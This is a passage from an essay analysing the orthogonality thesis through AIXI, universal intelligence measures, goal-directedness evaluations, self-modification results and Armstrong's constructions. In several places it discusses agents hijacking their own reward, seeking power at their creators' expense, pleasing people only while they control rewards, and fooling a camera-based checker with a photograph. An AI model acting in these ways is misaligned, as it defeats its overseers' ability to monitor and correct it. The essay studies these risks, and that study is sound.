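The forecasts and the search are the same in every row. We can add an earlier step, at which the agent may give a mechanic one meal to make action 1 certain to work. Both agents know the same things about the mechanic. Working backwards, the paperclip agent expects 10 paperclips if it gives up the meal and 9 if it doesn't, so it gives up the meal. The meals agent will take action 2 either way, which leaves it with 6 meals if it gives one up and 7 if it doesn't, so it keeps the meal.

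The computation needed grows very fast. Line 1 visits every complete history, and with 10 actions, 10 observations and 20 steps there are 10⁴⁰ of them.

The fixed end also matters, because without it some goals have no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example. The agent has a button that gives a reward only the first time it is pressed, and the reward is 1 − 1/*t* if that happens at step *t*. With a limit of 100 steps, the agent should press at the last one and get 0.99. With no limit, waiting one more step always gives a larger reward, but waiting forever gives nothing. The existence form still holds if we ask only for an agent that comes as close as we like to the ideal, since pressing at step 1,000 already gives 0.999.

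*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives conditions that guarantee a best policy for agents that never stop. The conditions are that there are finitely many actions and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less, so that their weights have a finite sum. Rewards in the distant future then have little effect on a policy's value. If each step counts half as much as the one before, two policies that agree for the first 10 steps differ in value by at most about 0.001.

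### AIXI

The agent in the finite proof starts with the true probabilities, so it never has to learn anything, and learning is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter removed that assumption in 2000 with AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that begins without knowing what kind of world it is in. At each step *t* it receives a percept *e*ₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*ₜ. With a lifetime of *m* steps, its next action is

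*x*ₜ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₘ) × ξ(*e*₁…*e*ₘ | *x*₁…*x*ₘ)

where

ξ(*e*₁…*e*ₘ | *x*₁…*x*ₘ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(*e*₁…*e*ₘ | *x*₁…*x*ₘ)

In the first line, each max runs over the agent's possible actions at one step, and each Σ runs over the percepts that might follow. Read from right to left, this alternation is backward induction. "Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum. The bracket is the total reward from now until the end.

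The second line replaces the true environment with a weighted mixture of all environments ν that, roughly speaking, a computer program could generate. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so each extra bit halves the weight. The last factor is the probability of the percepts under ν, given the stated actions. These include past percepts, so an environment that gives them low probability counts for less in the mixture.

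Suppose AIXI considers only two environments, with programs of 10 and 13 bits. The shorter program starts with eight times the weight of the longer one. If the shorter program gave a probability of 1/16 to what has happened so far, and the longer one gave it a probability of 1, the odds of the shorter to the longer become 8 × 1/16 to 1, or 1 to 2, so AIXI gives the longer program a probability of two thirds.

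The sum over environments has to stay inside the maxima, because AIXI's later choices can depend only on what it has done and perceived. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) puts the sum in front of them. Read literally, that version lets the agent plan separate later actions for each environment, as though it were about to learn which one it was in.

AIXI is the best agent in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with these weights (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Other agents may do better in any particular environment.

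Armstrong uses AIXI to prove the orthogonality thesis for theoretical agents. He argues that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal that is sent when the world matches the goal, and that AIXI will pursue whatever signal it receives. His second construction is a supercomputer outside the universe that knows the laws of physics, predicts events and advises an obedient agent inside. He grants that neither is possible in practice, but the existence form of the thesis doesn't require that if it covers every logically possible agent.

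AIXI is also a concrete example of Fox and Shulman's argument that intelligence alone does not reliably lead to benevolence. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010), a summary of a talk by Fox, explains that benevolence as a means to other goals depends on other people's power to monitor, punish and reward, which they may not have over a superintelligence. AIXI's formula contains no term for human welfare, so AIXI will care about it only if somebody makes the rewards, *r*, depend on it. AIXI has a reason to please people while they control its rewards, but loses that reason if it can secure the rewards without them.

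### Where the goal sits

To call AIXI highly intelligent, we need a measure of intelligence. The usual one comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who surveyed psychologists' definitions and distilled them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent π can expect in μ. The weights are the same as AIXI's. Deep Blue has a very low score, because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off scores higher. AIXI has the highest score of all, which is no accident, since Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations.

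In this formula, the reward comes from the environment. Legg and Hutter chose this because building a goal into the agent would limit each agent to one goal. An agent maximises the reward it receives, so "in a sense its goal is fixed", but the behaviour that earns reward varies between environments. This is a sensible way to test general ability, but it doesn't describe an agent with a goal of its own.

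In an environment that rewards winning at chess but also contains a paperclip machine, a high-scoring agent plays chess. A real paperclip maximizer uses the machine instead and gets no reward, however many paperclips it makes. It would do similarly badly in other environments where making paperclips doesn't earn reward. So if I(*a*) in the existence form means Υ, the thesis looks false for paperclips, because the highest-scoring agents all pursue reward.

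Armstrong's pairing has the same problem. AIXI with a paperclip reward maximizes the reward, and it will get that reward without making paperclips if it finds a way. According to *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, nobody can make AIXI solve arbitrary tasks, because it eventually hijacks its own reward. Wyeth and Hutter likewise consider it arguable that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. Taken literally, then, AIXI is weak evidence for the thesis, because every version of it has the same final goal.

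The remedy is to move the goal from the environment into the agent. In AIXI's formula, the total reward (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₘ) gives way to U(*x*₁*e*₁…*x*ₘ*e*ₘ), a utility function over whole histories. The measure changes in the same way, to

Υ_U(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × (the expected value of U if π acts in μ)

Each goal has its own scale, so we can compare agents with different goals by how far each one gets from the worst possible score for its goal to the best. If scores for paperclips range from 0.2 to 0.7, a paperclip agent that scores 0.6 has covered four fifths of the range and rates 0.8. The revised AIXI rates 1 for every U on which scores vary. This gives the existence form at the highest level of intelligence, although "intelligence" now means success at one's own goal rather than at whatever the environment rewards.

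Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for histories without a fixed end, a best policy exists for any continuous utility function. A utility function is continuous if events far enough in the future can change its value only slightly. The button that gives more utility the longer the agent waits fails this condition.

They also show that a complete goal has to cover histories that break off, because some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop making predictions partway through. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives 2 but has an even chance each time of ending the history before that reward arrives. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. If an ending means death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If an ending means only that the forecast has run out, and the agent assumes that it will go on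 receiving 1 per step, the lowest reward in this environment, always taking the risk is worth 4/3. Playing safe is therefore better under the first interpretation, and taking the risk is better under the second.

A utility function over histories is also limited because a history contains only what the agent did and perceived. An agent whose U counts the paperclips it sees through a camera does as well by taping a photograph of a million paperclips over the lens as by making them. AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI that bounds the length and running time of the programs it uses, has the same limitation.

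The finite proof can avoid the problem if μ also describes the world behind the observations. Line 1 then sets V(*h*) to the expected number of real paperclips given *h*, and the other lines don't change. Because μ accounts for the tape, the photograph doesn't raise V(*h*). Doing the same for AIXI is harder because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and we would need a rule for finding the paperclips inside any of them.

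### What depends on the choice of machine

No computer can run AIXI, because AIXI uses K, the length of the shortest program, which no algorithm can compute in general. But Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can score as close to AIXI as we like. Such an agent looks up AIXI's first *k* actions in a stored table and can then do anything, because with *k* large enough the remaining rewards hardly count. The same method works for a continuous utility function, so the existence form doesn't depend on an uncomputable agent. However, with 100 possible percepts and 20 steps, the table needs about 10³⁸ entries for the last step alone, which is too many for an agent of reasonable size.

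A more serious difficulty is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or reference machine. This hardly matters for measuring the complexity of a string, because switching machines changes K by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee.

Their main example is the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy π, however silly, and a small number such as 0.01, they construct a machine under which AIXI begins almost certain that the world is normal as long as it follows π but gives no reward after any departure from π. Following π produces no evidence against this belief, because a normal world and the punishing one look the same until the agent deviates. AIXI's confidence in the punishment stays at about 99%, so it expects less than 0.01 from deviating. It therefore follows π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

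If π predicts one bit in three correctly in a guessing game, this AIXI also gets a third of its guesses right, which is worse than tossing a coin. There is also some machine that makes "do nothing" score almost as high as possible. In another of Leike and Hutter's constructions, which works for an AIXI with a fixed lifetime, the machine scrambles the agent's actions with an unknown key, so that every action looks equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) adds a prior that prevents AIXI-tl from acting at all.

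Armstrong's statement that AIXI outperforms every other agent up to a finite constant predates these results and needs qualifying. AIXI still provably gets the top score for every utility function if the same machine defines both the agent and the measure. But then it gets the top score partly by definition, and under a bad machine the top-scoring agent doesn't deserve to be called intelligent.

A bad machine could also favour some goals over others. If it led agents to expect punishment only for starting to build paperclip factories, the paperclip agent would stay idle while the meals agent remained free to learn. Defenders and critics of the thesis therefore both have to choose the machine without looking at the goals. Nobody has found a uniquely natural machine. Leike and Hutter describe one attempt, which looked for a stable probability distribution over machines based on how easily each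 simulates the others, but no such distribution exists.

Extra exploration eases the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability and acts for a while as though it were true. Such an agent will sometimes test the dogma. But Leike and Hutter warn that enough exploration to guarantee good long-run performance can require actions the agent itself expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

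### Two reasons the result is close to trivial

One reason, which Armstrong gave for agents built around a utility function, is that the model allows any goal from the start. Someone who agrees with Gewirth that reasoning itself commits an agent to respecting others will reply that reason involves more than forecasting and maximising. The proof doesn't answer that objection, but it does refute the claim that nothing could forecast and plan superbly while aiming to make paperclips.

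The other reason is that every policy is best for some utility function. Take any policy π, and let U(*h*) be 1 if every action in *h* is the one that π prescribes, and 0 otherwise. Following π always gives a utility of 1, the maximum, so even an agent that rocks back and forth forever maximizes some utility function.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a debate about coherence arguments. These arguments hold that anyone who departs from expected utility theory is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Some people inferred that advanced AI will pursue goals. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah replied that maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply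 about the behavior of advanced AI?* applies this to a single run. Whatever an agent did, it could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

This weakens the existence form, partly because "has goal *g*" no longer picks out one goal. In the example with paperclips and meals, taking action 1 is optimal for an agent that wants many paperclips, one that wants few meals, or one that values action 1 for its own sake. It is also optimal under a constant utility function, which every policy maximises.

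Second, the rating scale stops measuring intelligence. A brick rates 1 relative to the goal of never doing anything, the same as a perfect paperclip maximizer relative to its own goal. If the set of goals includes every function over histories, the theorem also covers objects like bricks, which have no intelligence.

So a defender needs to restrict the goals. One natural restriction is that U must not be constant and may depend only on how things turn out, such as the final number of paperclips. Some behaviour then stops making sense. For example, if an agent has circular preferences among apples, bananas and cherries, no utility function over fruit makes each of its choices strictly best. A utility function over histories can, because it may value an apple chosen over a banana differently from an apple chosen over a cherry.

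A further restriction holds U fixed while the environment varies. An agent with a paperclip goal must then pursue paperclips with a working machine, a broken machine or no machine, which is close to Armstrong's behavioural test for having a goal. The brick fails this test for paperclips, but backward induction with the same U passes it in every finite environment if its forecasts are correct. With these restrictions, the existence form is not trivial, and the proof still works.

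Shah's critics mostly accept the logic and dispute its importance. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but argues that it misses an important link between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the coherence arguments create pressure towards having goals. Grace's claim is about what advanced AI will tend to be like, so it doesn't affect the existence proof.

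### When a system counts as having a goal

Recent work on AI systems runs into the same difficulty from the practical side, since researchers want to know whether a given system has goals and which ones. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares what an agent achieves on a task with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully. In symbols, goal-directedness is

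GD = (actual − baseline) / (full use − baseline)

where the baseline is the result of a policy that makes no use of the agent's abilities. If the baseline is 2 points, full use would give 10 and the agent gets 8, its GD is 6/8 = 0.75. A weak agent that does its best scores 1, and a strong one that doesn't try scores near 0, so the measure keeps ability apart from effort. But the researchers have to name the task first. The score shows how fully an agent applies itself to that task and doesn't reveal what it would pursue on its own.

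Good performance can also mislead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with a misaligned objective may look helpful because helpful behaviour serves that objective. Action 1 was ambiguous in the same way, but here more is at stake, which is a reason to examine what goes on inside a system as well as what it does.

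*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari, who drew on American case law about intent, that grades several signs of purpose separately. One scale measures whether a system forms and keeps a stable goal. Purely reactive behaviour gets the lowest grade, and assessors check whether the goal survives ambiguous instructions and attempts to redirect the system. Other scales cover foresight, initiative, commitment over time and consistent reasoning. The rocking agent is perfectly steady, but it would do badly on foresight, because its predictions, if it makes any, never change what it does.

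*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions whether any such test can be objective, arguing that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This is not a problem for the agents in the proofs, because their goal is a term in the formula that defines them. A neural network has no such formula, so a claim that it has the goal *g* depends on which model of it we adopt and which goals that model allows.

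## Arguing it for agents that are efficient and that people could build

Backward induction and AIXI show that an agent with unlimited computation could plan perfectly for almost any goal. A real machine can't examine 10⁴⁰ histories, so it has to guess which few are worth examining, use rules of thumb and reuse old answers. The proof doesn't cover those shortcuts. They may work equally well for every goal, but if they work well for some and badly for others, the existence form could be true while the efficiency form is false.

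The simplest ideal agents also cannot modify themselves, so they leave open whether an agent that can examine and rewrite itself would end up with particular goals. On Arbital, Yudkowsky answers with research on "tiling agents", which can rewrite themselves or build successors without losing their goal. The formulas in this research accept any utility function. But as of early 2017, the latest versions needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about. If a statement of size *n* takes 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, size 5 takes about four billion steps and size 6 about 18 billion billion.

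Yudkowsky argues that anyone who expects every AI to end up valuing all sapient life has to explain why engineers could make such a procedure efficient for protecting life but not for making paperclips. That is a fair demand, but nobody had an efficient version for either goal, so the lack of a known difference is weak evidence that there isn't one. Christiano, commenting under the same article, thought the result for unbounded agents was the only robust argument for the thesis, and that this result doesn't bear on efficiency.

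### Wanting paperclips and working for them

Yudkowsky's main argument for the efficiency form is the story of the aliens who pay us for every paperclip. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. To earn the money, we would have to answer two questions. How many paperclips would a given plan produce? Which plan would produce a great many?
2. We could answer them about as well as we answer other practical questions.
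3. Both are questions of fact. The output of a factory doesn't depend on why anyone wants to know it.
4. So there could be an agent that answers both questions as well as we would, and then carries out the plan with the highest number, though nobody pays it.
5. That agent wants paperclips for their own sake, and it needs no more computation than we did.

Step 3 uses David Hume's observation that statements about what is the case differ in kind from statements about what ought to be. The argument requires only the weaker claim that an agent can work out the facts about paperclips without first settling what is good.

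Step 4 is open to question because it assumes that we can remove a person's motives and keep their ability to plan. People don't plan only by answering questions of fact. Someone fascinated by physics may discover electromagnetism, which an agent interested only in paperclips may never look for. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who makes this objection is claiming to know a better plan for making paperclips than the agent does. He argues that a capable agent would know that plan too, and would study physics to make more paperclips.

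The reply works when the agent can forecast what the research will bring. Suppose that research takes a tenth of the budget and on average raises output by half. Doing it yields 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 times as many paperclips, so the maximizer does it. But early students of electricity could not have forecast what it would be good for. An agent with built-in curiosity would explore anyway. A paperclip maximizer could notice that exploration tends to be useful and set aside time for it, but it would have to work that out, which the curious agent doesn't need to do. This could be a real disadvantage of having a narrow goal, though nobody knows how large.

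Christiano suggested other ways the efficiency form could fail. A powerful agent may contain many internal processes and need constant effort to stop some of them from growing for their own sake at the expense of its overall goal. An agent that simply wanted to expand its influence could avoid some of that effort. Some useful algorithms may also be good only at optimizing sensory input, so that directing them at the outside world uses up a fixed share of the agent's resources. Or the goal may have to shape behaviour at every level, which would make a complicated goal less efficient to pursue than a simple one. In all these cases, human values are more likely than paperclips to be the less efficient goal. Christiano therefore thought that most plausible failures of the thesis would be bad news.

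To falsify the efficiency form, we would have to show that every agent that wanted paperclips would do worse at making them than some agent with the same resources that was paid to make them. One clumsy paperclip maximizer wouldn't show that. We would need a theorem, or a long record of failures by agents with one group of goals but not by agents with others.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible but argues that such a trivial goal makes extra work for an agent, which has to keep translating between its improving picture of the physical world and a rough human idea of bent wire. The essay also lists evidence that would count against this argument, including increasingly capable models that keep their literal training targets while their understanding of the world changes greatly, and self-modifying systems that protect whatever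 goals they inherited.

### The number of possible minds

An older argument appeals to the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible minds, and so that many chances for at least one of them to want paperclips.

The same argument could be made about beliefs, and it would show equally well that some brilliant mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5. Most people would expect a mind like that to be weak or defective in other ways, and someone who finds paperclips an equally strange thing to want can say the same about the maximizer. In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, Anton Geraschenko (2016), the reader who raised the case of circular preferences, compares the argument to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many whole numbers. No whole number does, even though there are infinitely many.

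Yudkowsky conceded that the size of mind space isn't enough to complete the argument. He still found the point useful against people who ask what "AI" will want, as if AI were a single foreign tribe.

He also argued that the comparison with 2 + 2 = 5 breaks down because a false belief can make an agent's plans fail. A builder who takes two boxes of two bolts and expects five will come up one short, but wanting paperclips causes no mistake of that kind. An agent that thinks the sky is probably green can also check a sensor and change its mind, but no sensor reading gives a paperclip maximizer a reason, by its own standard, to want something else.

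This is a good answer, but it relies on the alien argument's idea that preferences can vary without affecting predictions. The number of possible minds alone supports at most the existence form.

### Whether an agent would keep its goal

The efficiency form also fails if some goals are especially hard to keep, so its defenders need an argument that goals last. Their usual example is Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. He would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he expects that taking it would lead to murders. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximizer would refuse to become a lover of all sapient life, because it would then make fewer paperclips. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that nearly any intelligent system would protect its goal for this reason.

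Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Let honest play be worth 0.5 per step on average, and let each step count 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that honest play is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 in all. After the command, the new function would give 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, but the agent would no longer bother to win, so the old function would give 0. (The numbers are invented.)

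- An agent that judges the future by its present utility function compares 5 with 0 and leaves the function alone.
- An agent that judges the future by whatever function it will have at the time compares 5 with 10 and types the command.
- An agent that doesn't foresee how the change will affect its own behaviour expects 5 either way, so it has no reason to avoid the command.

Everitt and colleagues proved that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function. *AGI Safety Literature Review* notes that common kinds of learning agent don't meet these conditions. Model-free agents, which learn how good actions are without building a model of the world, don't evaluate future scenarios by a current utility function. Q-learning, a standard method that learns about one way of acting while following another,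 doesn't predict how a modification would affect its later choices. The goal itself must also not favour modification, and a goal learned from data may not meet this condition.

Even an agent that meets the conditions may lose its goal if it makes small mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered an agent that can gain between 0 and 1 at each step and whose choices always come within a small amount ε of the best expected value. They measured how much of the value still available at step *t* the agent could lose through its modifications. The worst case is

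loss at step *t* = ε / γ^(*t* − 1), up to a limit of 1 / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is 0.01 at the first step and about 1.7 at step 50. By step 67 it has reached the limit of 10, which is everything. The reason is that the agent discounts the future. Seen from the start, an event at step 67 counts for about a thousandth of its size, so a total loss at that point costs about 0.01 today, and the agent is careless about amounts that small.

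An agent that always picks the best action but has a slightly wrong utility function does much better. Its worst loss is 2ε / (1 − γ), which is 0.2 here however long the agent runs. These are worst cases for agents that can make any change to themselves at any time and that no human corrects. Tětek and colleagues don't predict that a typical agent will do so badly, but they do show that an agent may fail to keep a goal it wants to keep.

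People also knowingly choose education, travel and marriage, all of which change what they care about. Language models lose track of goals too. The *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift followed language-model agents over more than 100,000 tokens of text. All of them drifted more when a long task required them to adapt and included pressure against the goal, though some kept to their goals far better than others.

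This doesn't affect the existence form of the thesis, which requires only that the pairing of goal and intelligence occur. The result in Tětek and colleagues applies to every utility function, so it doesn't weaken the efficiency form either, as it would if some goals drifted more than others. An agent that made small mistakes would be in the same position whether it cared about human welfare, worked for pay or maximized paperclips.

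### Armstrong's constructions

To argue that people could build an intelligent agent with a given goal G, Armstrong collects ways of getting one. He begins with agents that could exist in our universe, whether or not people could build them. He imagines asking a being like AIXI, with impossible resources, to design an AI that fits in our world and serves G as well as possible. The AI it designs could exist even though the designer could not.

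This assumes that a good design exists. If only clumsy agents can serve G in our world, the ideal designer will produce the least clumsy one. That agent might not have G as its goal, since an agent with some other goal might bring about G more reliably, like the AI that gives itself an aversion to breaking promises. So the construction illustrates the claim but doesn't prove it, and it gives no evidence that people could find the design.

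Armstrong then lists what someone who denies the thesis has to accept about at least one goal G:

- No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
- A being with unlimited time and intelligence that wanted to design one would fail.
- A highly motivated human society would fail too, even with a million years and huge resources.
- Such a society could not achieve G by its own efforts either, and nor could any society of aliens.
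- No pattern of rewards and no evolutionary pressure could produce an efficient agent with goal G.

He finds these claims extraordinarily strong but says that the later ones all follow from the first, so the length of the list doesn't strengthen his case. A critic who has a reason to accept the first will accept the rest. The claim about a human society is the hardest to believe, because people will work very effectively at odd tasks under a large enough threat or reward. But a society that pursues G to avoid destruction has survival as its final goal and G as a means, so someone who doubted step 4 of the alien argument will doubt this example too.

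For human-level AI that people could build, Armstrong starts from the range of human motives. If a human has had a certain goal and we can program human-level AI, he thinks it reasonable to suppose that we could build one with a similar goal. The clearest case is a digital copy of a particular person's brain. Humans with very different goals have included religious saints, serial killers, firefighters, conceptual artists and the crowds who enjoyed public executions. We could push such goals further, for example by rewarding a copied saint for ever more saintly behaviour. More speculatively, we could take a charity worker devoted to saving distant lives and replace "saving lives" with "maximising paperclips".

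This argument assumes that we can copy human minds or imitate them closely. The paperclip case also assumes that we can edit one goal and leave the rest of the mind working. Without that editing, the range of possible goals is wide but still human, and real people, even serial killers, have many goals at once. A goal is within this range if even one person has ever had it, so the argument can't show how common that goal would be among AIs.

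To get beyond human final goals, Armstrong turns instrumental goals into final ones. People's instrumental goals vary much more than their final goals, and his examples include solving equations, walking dogs and putting sharks into tanks. Someone with a gun to your head can make you pursue almost any of them. Armstrong imagines a machine that contains a similar threat. One part is a human-level AI that values its own survival above everything else. The other is a simple program that measures progress towards G and punishes or erases the AI if there isn't enough. The whole machine then pursues G. Armstrong expects that if the AI is anything like a human, it will come to adopt G as its own goal, as some hostages come to side with their captors, and the threat will no longer be necessary.

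This construction needs a goal that the simple program can measure, and a clever part that can't fool the program. The clever part has a strong incentive to fool it. If the program counts paperclips through a camera, for example, the clever part could cover the lens with a photograph of paperclips. The construction therefore works best for goals that are easy to check, such as the number of coins in a locked vault, and badly for a goal like human flourishing.

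Armstrong adds that we could change an AI's goals by introducing random errors and then restore its intelligence, build an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to thwart somebody else, or merge several agents that bargain over a joint goal. He concludes that people could almost certainly give a human-level AI any goal that humans can understand. Each method widens the range of goals an AI could have, but none shows that developers would choose those goals or produce them by accident.

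For superintelligence, his main construction joins two machines. One is an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would follow from a certain decision. The other is a human-level AI with goal G, which asks the oracle about each possible action and takes the one that serves G best. Together they form a superintelligent agent with goal G, so anyone who says that no superintelligence could have G has to say that nobody can build such an oracle.

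If a plan has 20 steps with 10 options each, there are 10²⁰ plans, and a human-level AI can't ask the oracle about them all. The oracle has to suggest good plans itself, for whatever goal the questioner has. Armstrong thinks we should expect this, because any superintelligence has to look ahead, design actions and choose among them. On his opponents' view, agents with some goals have this general skill but would lose it if their goals changed. Still, a critic who doubts that planning skill can serve any goal will also doubt that we can build this oracle. An oracle might also do more than answer questions. Taylor mentions the worry that one could manipulate events to make its predictions come true.

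### Missing some goals or reaching only a few

These constructions are more persuasive against Convergence than against Incompleteness, which is only the claim that some large categories of goals are out of reach. Armstrong argues that anyone who accepts Convergence must believe that, for the vast majority of goals, a superintelligence with the goal is possible and someone who has the goal is able to build a superintelligence. They must also believe that every attempt to give the superintelligence that goal fails, even when the builder knows about the danger and works to avoid it, and that an AI improving itself step by step fails in the same way.

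He also thinks Convergence seems more plausible because of how it is worded. "All rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds sensible, but "all superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task" sounds ridiculous. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

The argument about builders assumes that people and AIs who try to pass on a goal will often succeed. Goal drift is a reason to doubt that, but it doesn't support Convergence either. Armstrong asks why failed attempts should all produce the same few goals rather than a wider range of goals than anyone intended.

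Incompleteness is harder to rule out, since it is quite plausible that some kinds of goals are possible in theory but beyond any method we have. How much that matters depends on which goals are missing. If they were all strange goals about prime numbers, we would lose little. But if developers could build paperclip maximizers and not AIs that cared about people, the buildable form of the thesis would be false and the danger would be greater.

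### Training on almost any reward

Dung starts from how developers already train AI, whereas Armstrong's constructions are imaginary. Developers train most leading systems, including commercial language models, with some reinforcement learning, which is training on a reward signal. The same methods work for very different rewards. Large models capable of sophisticated processing will learn to maximize something as simple as a video game score. The skill comes from training and the target from the reward function, and developers can change either without changing the other.

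Dung takes this to support the thesis for superintelligences that people create in a similar way. To undermine it, he says, a critic would have to show that certain problem-solving abilities require certain final goals, or that an agent must have such goals to learn those abilities.

His caveat about sparse rewards is serious. If a system gets a reward only after exactly the right 20 actions, with 10 options for each, random attempts succeed about once in 10²⁰ tries, so the system has almost nothing to learn from. It is also unclear whether every reward could produce broad abilities. A system that learns only to get a high score in one game may be good only at that game. If broad ability needs broad rewards, then intelligence limits goals, at least indirectly. The argument also may not extend to systems trained in other ways, some of which may have no goals at all.

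Another gap in the argument is its premise that the reward fixes the final goal. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* relies on the view that the reward shapes a system's thinking without becoming what the system wants. Evolution, for example, favored ancestors who had more descendants, yet many people use birth control. If AI training works like that, developers can still choose any reward, but they may not get the goal they chose, so the buildable form of the thesis doesn't follow.

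### Goals that are mixed up with abilities

The alien argument and the oracle construction both keep the goal separate from the skill. Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* points out that systems trained by machine learning often don't. In a fully separated design, a world model predicts what will happen, a planner proposes actions and a reward function ranks the results. You can replace any of the three and keep the others. But planning afresh for every decision takes a lot of computation, so developers usually train a policy that goes directly from situations to actions. Training builds what was rewarded into the policy, so it may be useless for another goal, and it may never have learned facts that matter only for other goals.

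For example, suppose a planner uses a million operations per decision, while a trained policy uses 10 billion operations in training and 100 per decision after that. Over 100,000 decisions with one goal, the planner uses 100 billion operations and the policy about 10 billion. But if the goal changes every 1,000 decisions, the planner uses 1 billion operations per goal and the policy still uses about 10 billion, because each new goal requires new training. Separation therefore takes less computation than specialisation only when goals change often.

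Millidge argues only against orthogonality at runtime, the ability to switch goals. Readers pointed out that the thesis is normally about design, and Millidge agreed to look for another name, perhaps "well-factoredness". Millidge's objection doesn't apply to the existence, buildable and efficiency forms, which all allow a different agent for each goal, and a specialised paperclip agent may need few resources. The objection does count against the picture of intelligence as an engine that we can attach to a new goal with no extra resources. It also makes Armstrong's idea of swapping one goal inside a working mind look harder to carry out.

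Deep learning raises a related difficulty, because models learn their skills from examples, and there are far more examples for some goals than for others. People have recorded an enormous number of conversations in which someone helps someone else, but hardly any examples of someone running a thousand-year project to fill a galaxy with paperclips. If intelligence depends mainly on knowledge, and the available knowledge favours some goals, the other goals will be harder to instil and AIs will pursue them less well.

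A defender can accept all this and reply that how well an AI pursues a goal is separate from whether it tries to. That reply protects the existence form but is not enough for the efficiency form, which is about how well agents do. A better reply for the efficiency form is that a shortage of data about galactic paperclip projects handicaps the paid agent as much as the agent that wants paperclips, so the shortage is part of the difficulty of the goal. Data is also not always the limit, since AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The objection does count against the buildable form, or at least against the claim that developers could instil almost any goal with their present methods, because nobody can train an AI to have a goal if nobody can collect or generate examples that pick it out.

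Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) argues more generally against separating goals from intelligence. She argues that agents don't divide into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed. One of her arguments is that we can shift content from beliefs to values without changing what an agent does. For example, an agent that thinks sun and rain equally likely will make the same choices as one that thinks rain twice as likely as sun but cares half as much about what happens in the rain.

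| | Worth in sun | Worth in rain | First agent's expected utility | Second agent's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picnic | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2.67 |
| Museum | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The "worth" columns are for the first agent. The second agent values each outcome in the rain column half as much. Both agents choose the picnic, and they would agree on any other choice too, because the second agent's totals are always two thirds of the first's. Their behaviour therefore can't tell us whether they differ in belief or in value. Nobody thinks that beliefs are independent of intelligence, so Taylor doubts that values are. This is one of her weaker arguments, as she says herself. A defender can reply that only part of the mixture of belief and value changes with learning, and call the rest the goal. Taylor sees no evidence that real agents divide that way.

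A stronger argument is that a goal has to be about something in the agent's description of the world, and a more intelligent agent will describe the world differently. Paperclips are a natural category for an agent that thinks about desks and stationery, but a very awkward one for an agent that thinks in terms of quantum fields. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to carry the old goal over into the new description. So intelligence affects which goals come naturally to an agent.

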